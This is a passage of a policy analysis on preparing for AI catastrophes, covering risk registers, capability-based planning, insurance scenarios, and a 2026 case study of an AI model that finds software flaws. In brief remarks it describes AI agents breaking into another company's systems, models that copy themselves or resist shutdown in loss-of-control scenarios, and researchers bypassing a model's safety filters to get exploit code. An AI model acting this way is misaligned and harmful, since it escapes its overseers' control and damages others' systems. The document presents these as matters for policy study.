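A longer horizon would not solve the whole problem, because the UK government also classifies AI as a chronic risk. In 2023 the Cabinet Office limited the register to discrete events that may require an emergency response. Slower problems now belong in the government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 medium- and long-term risks. When asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss of control, the minister Dan Jarvis answered that the 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk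 (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). That classification is reasonable for growing dependence on AI, but a model that copied itself onto rented computers would be an emergency within hours.

The July 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added seven risks, including attacks on digital infrastructure, water systems and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Defence Online (2026) links the update to AI making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. The register can therefore cover AI when AI worsens a familiar type of emergency.

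A government can be unprepared even for a danger at the top of its risk register. Britain ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020. It had correctly predicted a pandemic but prepared for the wrong virus. Its plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Officials had also told a Lords committee that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the 2023 debate, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2023).

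The committee's 2021 report urged the government to stop relying on forecasts of separate risks and build general preparedness, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees, a member of the committee, also asks for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable, and for plans that extend perhaps 20 years ahead. Resources are limited, so even general preparation requires some judgment about what is likely.

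### Rating abilities against many scenarios

Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do. American defence planners have used it for decades, and Dutch flood planners use a related approach. It draws on robust decision making, a method for finding policies under deep uncertainty that have acceptable results across many futures instead of the best result in the most likely one. Planners also choose signposts, which are conditions that would lead them to revisit the plan.

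Mengesha and colleagues applied this to AI in a pilot published in August 2026. They chose four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they set three yes-or-no questions in advance. For biological attacks, the questions were whether someone intends the harm, whether the person has authority to use the AI system in that way, and whether access to the capability is widespread rather than concentrated. The answers form eight possible combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each. When several fitted, they chose the most severe.

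This procedure guards against bias from the choice of scenarios. US homeland security planners once derived a list of national abilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list favoured abilities for dealing with terrorists. The people who choose the fixed questions can still introduce bias, but fixing the questions lets critics see where it might enter.

The team then listed 65 government abilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. For each scenario, raters decide whether the ability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply whichever decision rule suits its aims:

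| Decision rule | An ability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly and nothing else could replace it |
| Worst case | It has no substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence |

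Under most of these rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were among the top-ranked abilities. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore begin with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination helps in many crises but seldom stops one by itself. Mobilising institutions met this rule in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model met it in 32%, the highest share of any ability.

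Some of this agreement comes from the design. Four of the five rules count an ability even if it helps only partly, so they were likely to produce similar rankings. The fifth rule uses a different standard of effectiveness and produced a different ranking.

The raters judged that a government would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 abilities they assessed in advance rather than improvise them. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist, but few institutions have practised shutting down an AI system that resists.

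In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work 28% of the time. A government that built half of them might gain very little, so it may do better to prepare fully for one kind of crisis than partly for every kind.

All these numbers are provisional. The team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and its own members did the rating. A full exercise with 28 scenarios would require about 9,100 judgments from every rater. Because each scenario has equal weight, the choice of scenarios affects the ranking. Weighting them by likelihood would require the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid. The pilot shows that a small team can run such an exercise, but a government should not base its budget on the results.

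Two of the recommendations cost little and do not depend on the scores. A government can name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check whether officials already have working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite a finding by Chatham House, a London think tank, that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 rather than before them.

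### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock apply the idea of option value to all AI regulation. They recommend that governments avoid heavy restrictions for now while building the ability to impose good ones later, a strategy they call radical optionality. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, that its military uses will eventually require some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

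The first step is to gather information. Developers would publish some facts about their models and privately report more sensitive ones to an agency that can keep them secure. Auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers, even if their employer had broken no rule. Agencies would also learn to run their own tests, so that they would not have to learn how during a crisis.

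Governments would hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency. Hiring may be the hardest part, because private AI companies can pay many times a government salary.

The third element is flexible legal authority. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would soon have been out of date, because within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the figure, while an agency with the authority to define the covered models could have acted sooner. However, start-ups may want a fixed figure so that they can be sure the law will not suddenly apply to them.

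Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on such measures. They would accept a 95% chance that a measure was wasted in return for a 5% chance that it helped. This is the weakest part of their case, because experts and political capital are scarce however much money is available. A small chance of helping also justifies a lot of effort and spending only if the likely benefit is even larger, and estimating that benefit requires the forecast they wanted to do without. The more modest claim, that governments should be willing to waste some money on preparation, is much easier to defend.

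### Objections from both sides

Some critics fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of this concern. They think the US government has already abused its existing powers in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that weakened agencies and contradictory aims undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. People who distrust a government may still want it to know more about dangerous models, but they have good reason to limit what it can do with that information.

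The opposite objection is that preparation may be too little. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, concedes that anyone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm will think optionality does not go far enough, though they should still prefer it to doing nothing. The objection is stronger than this suggests. Suppose officials learn from a company's private report that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen. If they have no power to stop the release, they still have to pass a law, and the report has saved them only part of the lead time.

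The two objections conflict, because a power strong enough to stop a dangerous release is also strong enough to punish a company that has displeased the government. An if-then rule passed in advance could reduce both problems. It could allow a temporary halt after a specified test result, with quick court review and an end date. Winter and Bullock list such conditional rules among their flexible tools. Broader powers are also under discussion. The proposed Kill Switch Act includes emergency orders, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying them, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

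### Permissionless innovation and a higher bar for action

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer would have governments do less. Under "permissionless innovation", people may develop a technology without prior approval, while the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Supporters can point to the early internet, which flourished while the US government left it largely alone.

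Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, however badly governments have regulated nuclear power. They think support for permissionless innovation usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. Their argument seems right for the most dangerous capabilities, where punishing someone after the harm can't replace preventing it. Thierer's approach is more persuasive for the great majority of AI products, which courts can deal with under ordinary law. However, the internet's lasting security flaws are a reason not to leave a technology entirely alone.

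Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes a position between these two. In his 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How I Approach AI Policy*, he writes that he needs more confidence in a prediction to recommend a costly public policy than to make a personal decision, because rules tend to persist and the people who write them often make subtle mistakes about the future. He therefore favours "no regrets" measures that would be useful whether or not transformative AI arrives.

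Ball opposed SB 1047 because he thought the models of 2024 could not reflect on their answers and correct mistakes well enough to make a near-term catastrophe plausible. He publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. He decided it had when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, and a year later he supported SB 53. Ball had named in advance the evidence that would change his mind, as critics of evidence-based policy have asked their opponents to do. But SB 53 was also a lighter bill than SB 1047, so it is unclear how much the evidence alone changed his position.

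By May 2026 Ball was calling for urgency. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026), a New York Times essay, he and a co-author from the other party describe AI as an immediate risk to national security and complain that Washington has no strong plan. Someone with a high bar for action can change course within weeks of new evidence, but a legislature takes longer. The law that Ball came to support took effect more than a year after o1 appeared.

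### Strengthening society instead of restricting models

Instead of restricting AI models, governments can make the targets of attacks harder to damage. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called on countries to strengthen their defenses (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker used a closed American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI at all.

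Governments also need less of a forecast to justify resilience, because it protects against other dangers too. Suppose manual controls would cost a water company £10 million and prevent £100 million of damage if its digital systems failed. If the controls protected only against an AI-assisted attack, they would be worth buying once the chance of such an attack reached 10%. But if ordinary faults and criminals already create an 8% chance of failure, the controls would be worth buying once AI added two percentage points.

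The case for resilience is weaker for dangers from which society cannot recover and for defences that take longer to install than attackers take to adopt a new model. Screening DNA orders, for instance, works only if nearly all suppliers take part. Resilience also helps least against loss of control, where the pilot found the largest gap in what governments could improvise, so a government that relied on resilience alone would be best protected against the dangers it already understood.

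### A body that joins weak signals

Before a danger becomes obvious, several organisations may each hold a small piece of evidence about it. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council to combine such evidence. Her example of failure is the summer of 2001, when an FBI memo had flagged suspicious students at flight schools in Arizona and intelligence officers knew that two al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, but nobody combined the reports in time.

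Every week, the council would bring technical leaders from AI companies together with senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the government should do if it were true. The council would send a classified assessment, with the evidence on both sides, to one White House official with the authority to order tests or convene an emergency response.

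The value of combining signals depends on whether they are independent. Suppose officials give a danger a 5% chance of being real, and then receive three reports, each twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 30%. If all three trace back to one engineer's suspicion, it rises only to about 10%. The council's staff would need to find out where each report came from, which is hard when companies and spy agencies protect their sources.

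A council that looked for the most dangerous story every week could also produce 52 alarming assessments a year. Easterly's requirement to list the evidence against each story would help, as would a record of which past warnings proved false. Another problem is that the companies would supply much of the evidence about their own products. In July 2026, OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A council relying on OpenAI for evidence could not have discussed the break-in until then. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, responded to the incident by calling for better flows of information and more government capacity to evaluate new risks.

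### Putting a price on imagined disasters

Insurers normally estimate losses from past events, which makes a ghost risk hard to insure. They faced the same difficulty with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which certain insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes adapting the programme's annual exercise called the data call.

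Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to reply since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate the claims for property damage, lost business and injuries, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

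Such an exercise can expose a gap before anyone suffers from it. According to *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026), the Treasury's modelled attack on Virginia data centres would cause $14.6 billion in insured losses, 88% of them in a category of cover that the programme was not designed to handle. But the programme has never paid a claim, so nobody has been able to compare the insurers' estimates with a real attack.

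The theory comes from an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. Writing scenarios moves some disasters from the third group to the second, where analysts can estimate how often they might occur and how much they would cost. A detailed scenario also shows where somebody could intervene. For instance, if a plot requires both advice from a chatbot and materials from a laboratory, a suspicious conversation could prompt a check on the laboratory.

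Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and independent underwriters to price them. A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and underwriters who didn't write it can assign it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that separating the two jobs would calm exaggerated fears about AI as well as correct complacency.

The terrorism exercise does not test that claim, because insurers estimate only what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. A $240 billion disaster has an expected cost of $2.4 billion a year if it happens once a century, but only $24 million a year if it happens once in 10,000 years. Underwriters have no special knowledge of how often an AI system might escape control. Their damage estimates would still be useful, because the size of the harm helps determine whether a government should act on an uncertain warning or wait for a more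 reliable one. But insured losses would leave out much of the harm from a pandemic, and a disaster that spread across the world would be much harder to price than a plane crash in Virginia.

Private markets have not filled the gap. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check how careful its customers were. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety, to supply the missing data. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Developers with weaker safety practices would pay a higher rate, which would give them a financial reason to improve. Setting those rates requires a trusted measure of safety,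 which does not yet exist.

### What exists today

Britain comes closest to capability-based planning. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in the results. Mengesha and colleagues note that no official body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. The government is also reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for emergencies (UK government, 2026). Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

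The United States has the older list of abilities based on terrorism scenarios, but no equivalent for AI. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimated that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. California and New York have passed their own disclosure laws. However, California's special protection for whistleblowers at AI companies covers only staff who work on catastrophic risks. The European Union goes further on reporting, and its duty to report serious AI incidents has applied since August 2026.

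Easterly's council is only a proposal. It would build on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which her agency set up so that technology companies and officials could share information about threats. The collaborative had no weekly schedule, and no official had to act on its findings. The pricing exercise exists only for terrorism, and as of September 2026 Congress had not yet renewed the programme behind it, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026).

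## A danger that arrived: AI that finds and exploits software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them with almost no human help. Security agencies had expected something like it. By the autumn, criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using AI agents to break into organisations, though apparently with cheaper models than Anthropic's. The case is a useful test of the argument against waiting because it includes the forecasts, the demonstration and the attacks that followed, most of which can be dated.

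### Warnings and preparations before 2026

Before 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent, more effective and harder to detect by 2027, according to DCNN Magazine. It also expected organisations that could not afford good defences to fall further behind. The prediction about frequency was right, and if anything its date was slightly late, but the NCSC did not name a capability that anyone could test for.

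The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring AI's hacking abilities since 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. That spring's models exceeded even the faster trend.

The main preparations in the United States were state disclosure laws such as SB 53. Congress had passed no law designed to stop the release of a dangerous model. In the May 2026 essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Ball points out that the federal body responsible for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a budget of less than $10 million and no formal authorisation from Congress.

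### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then work out how to use it, for instance to take control of the machine. Until recently, only a small number of experts could do both well.

In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding such flaws.

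A developer has an interest in making its model sound impressive, so outside tests matter more. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

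AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six out of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three out of ten. If the 32 steps in the first simulation were independent, a rise in the success rate on each step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to produce the improvement there. AISI noted that the later version was not a new release, so a law that requires tests only when a company launches a model could miss a change like this.

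The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no staff or software defending them, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended organisations by itself, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines the results of about 15 tests, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. An official relying on that trend would have expected this level of ability in November instead of April.

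The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations may also have been looking much harder, since Anthropic had offered its partners and others up to $100 million worth of free use. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Earlier models may therefore have been able to find many of the same flaws, in which case part of the danger had arrived before anyone announced it.

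### The restricted release and the repairs

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The danger was then at the stage where a system has the capability but few people can use it. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the public first heard about it.

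By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards.

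Checking and repairing the flaws was now the slow part. The Record reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates they would have to install quickly. That rush came, and in October alone the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the software on most of the world's servers, fixed more than 1,000 flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update.

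Repairs on this scale suggest that the restricted release did some good, but a fix protects an organisation only after its staff install it. A software company with access to Mythos Preview could start repairing flaws in April, while a hospital using its products had to wait for the update and then find time to test and install it.

The US government also slowed defenders' access to the model. According to Ball, Anthropic appears to have asked the White House in the spring whether it could give access to some additional infrastructure companies, and the White House refused. Ball found no formal process or particular legal authority behind the decision. He called the arrangement a licensing system without a basis in law.

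### The executive order

On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on powerful AI models. He had scrapped an earlier version two weeks before, after industry objected, according to CIO Dive. Drafts had asked developers to give the government 90 days of access to a new model before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final order asks for 30 days.

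The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs.

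This has most of the parts of a trigger: a measurement, a threshold and an official who decides. It lacks a compulsory response. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The period of access is also short compared with the time repairs take. Anthropic's partners had been working for eight weeks when the order appeared, and the list of flaws was still growing faster than anyone could fix them.

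The order covers only hacking. The agencies do not have to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, although Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of that danger first.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

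Three days later the government used its existing export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive did not itself require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

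The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same code.

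The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

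Nearly all of the public evidence about this episode comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale. If its account is right, the government cut off a widely used product over an ability its users could get elsewhere. The directive also suited the problem poorly, since an American criminal could have used the same method as a foreign one. But the directive did show how quickly a government can act when it already has the power. It came three days after the release, whereas the executive order took eight weeks and compelled no developer to do anything.

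Anthropic argued that governments should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Without such rules, a developer could not have known beforehand what result would lead to a ban, and officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards was. Anthropic and several other companies have started to draft such a scale.

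### AI-assisted attacks in the autumn

When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, its experts had seen a surge in flaws found and fixed but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements may be compatible, because the attackers were not using newly discovered types of weakness. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that they combined freely available hacking programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster and more persistent than people could manage, and they cost little. The NCSC thought that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

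One of these programs, Artex, was designed to help organisations test their own defences. Its developers released it as open-source software in July, and hackers were misusing it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. Artex disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, too late to contain it. A search for exposed Artex control panels between June and late November found 8,427, nine in ten of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers.

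In the United States, the FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November and a broader warning on 5 December. In the second, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI says the campaigns had begun by October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. The title uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order tells agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been.

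The clearest figures come from Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that rate, the total for October would be about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's count includes every kind of unauthorised access, so it cannot show how much of the increase AI caused.

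### The interval between demonstration and misuse

Widespread misuse of AI for hacking began about four to six months after Mythos Preview was announced, depending on which report is used to date the misuse.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | 7 April | 0 |
| Executive order on early access | 2 June | 56 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | 66 |
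| Deadline for the clearinghouse | 2 July | 86 |
| Deadline for the testing process and voluntary framework | 1 August | 116 |
| Earliest reported misuse of Artex | August | 116–146 |
| Start of the rise in attacks seen by the NCSC | September | 147–176 |
| First FBI alert about Artex | 13 November | 220 |
| NCSC reports the rise | 24 November | 231 |

The responses that arrived in time were a company's own decision, a voluntary scheme and the use of an existing power. If Congress had started work on a law on 7 April and taken as long as the EU did with its AI Act, the law would have been ready in 2029. A government that waited for official confirmation of the attacks would have started in November, about two months after they began to increase.

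The US measures were timely, but they concentrated on the most capable closed models, while the attackers used cheap open models and a free program. Restricting Mythos Preview could therefore do little to stop these attackers. Better basic security would have helped more, as supporters of resilience would expect, and organisations could have started improving it years earlier without any forecast about AI.

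SB 1047 probably would not have prevented these attacks either, even if Newsom had signed it. It applied only to models that were very expensive to train, and Anthropic voluntarily held back its most dangerous model. Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored smaller models looks stronger after the autumn of 2026 than it did in 2024.

The interval also depends on what counts as the danger. The NCSC found that the attackers' programs made them faster and more persistent but gave them no new capability. Hacking of that kind did not require a model like Mythos Preview, so it might have increased in 2026 even if Anthropic had never built one. The more serious danger, that many people will be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, may still lie ahead. If Anthropic's June forecast is right, other developers will have models comparable to Mythos Preview between December 2026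 and June 2027.

There are signs that this stage is close. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. The test contains no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). By then, defenders had had almost eight months since the announcement to prepare for this greater danger, and nobody knew how much time they had left.

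### From disclosure to binding rules

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used Mythos Preview to argue that the time for relying on disclosure was over. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the main risks, so Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Legislators could aim stricter rules more accurately once the evidence was clear.

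Amodei thinks that moment has come. He wants independent testers to check every model above a certain level of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The law would limit this power to the four dangers and protect companies from political favouritism. He says much stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to threaten humanity as a whole, but advises against writing them yet.

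This is a reasonable use of option value, but its weakness is timing. Amodei asked for binding rules only after the capability had appeared, and he admits that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Disclosure also played a smaller part than expected under the strategy. The evidence that changed minds came mainly from a company's voluntary announcement and a British government test. A law passed in 2024 or 2025 that took effect only after a specified test result would have kept the advantage of waiting, with some of the legislative work done in advance.

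The debate soon moved on to automated AI research, a danger that had not yet arrived. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted these tools to exist before anyone had to decide whether to use them, which is the kind of preparation that the argument against waiting recommends.

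In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that goes well beyond testing before release. Developers would have to assess their risks and let outside evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

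Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported the September call. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture" (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*), meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge is plausible because large companies can absorb the cost of audits and evaluators more easily than new competitors can. The support of three rivals does not refute it, since all the established companies might gain from keeping newcomers out.

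Some of the proposals are hard to explain this way. The waiting period would fall on whichever company had the strongest model, and might let others catch up. Rules that apply only to the largest models would leave most small companies alone. Legislators can judge each measure by these effects without deciding what Amodei's motives are. According to Ball, Sacks himself seems to have accepted in the spring that models like Mythos Preview could not go straight to the public, so he and Amodei may disagree less about the danger than about who should control the response.

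On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents it as a goal for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). That order makes sense for a technology that crosses borders, but it means British legislation has to wait for international agreement, which is the slowest part of the process.

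### Whether a warning event brings good policy

Many people who want stronger AI policy expect a warning event to persuade others. Mythos Preview is some evidence that they are right. Senior officials in the Trump administration had played down the possibility of a catastrophe, then signed up to government testing within two months. Ball wrote in May that denying the problem may have "finally died as a strategy", at least among policymakers. The event was also close to an ideal warning, because it showed what a model could do before anyone used it to cause serious harm and gave officials something specific to measure.

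*Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay Leicht wrote before Mythos Preview, gives three reasons not to rely on such events. The first is that they may not come. If safeguards stop amateurs, the first people to cause visible harm could be well-resourced groups, and the harm could be enormous. Leicht also expects near misses and worrying test results to attract little attention. That prediction was too pessimistic, since test results for one unreleased model helped change American policy.

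His second reason is that people may not recognise a warning. An attack planned with AI can look like the work of a talented hacker, and investigators may discover AI's role only after the public has lost interest. In 2026 they recognised it within a few months, partly because the attackers' programs were easy to notice on the networks they entered and sometimes left their own names behind. The NCSC warns that later programs may be stealthier, which could leave investigators with much less evidence.

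The events of 2026 best support the third reason, which is that a warning can lead to a policy that is wrong or too narrow. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s. The French took the threat seriously, but in 1940 the German army went around them. The June directive, which sorted users by nationality, was a poor response to the weakness it was meant to address. The executive order is better designed, but it prepares the country only for the danger that has just appeared. Leicht adds that the first shock may matter more than later ones, because politicians will have taken sides and passed laws by the time the later ones come.

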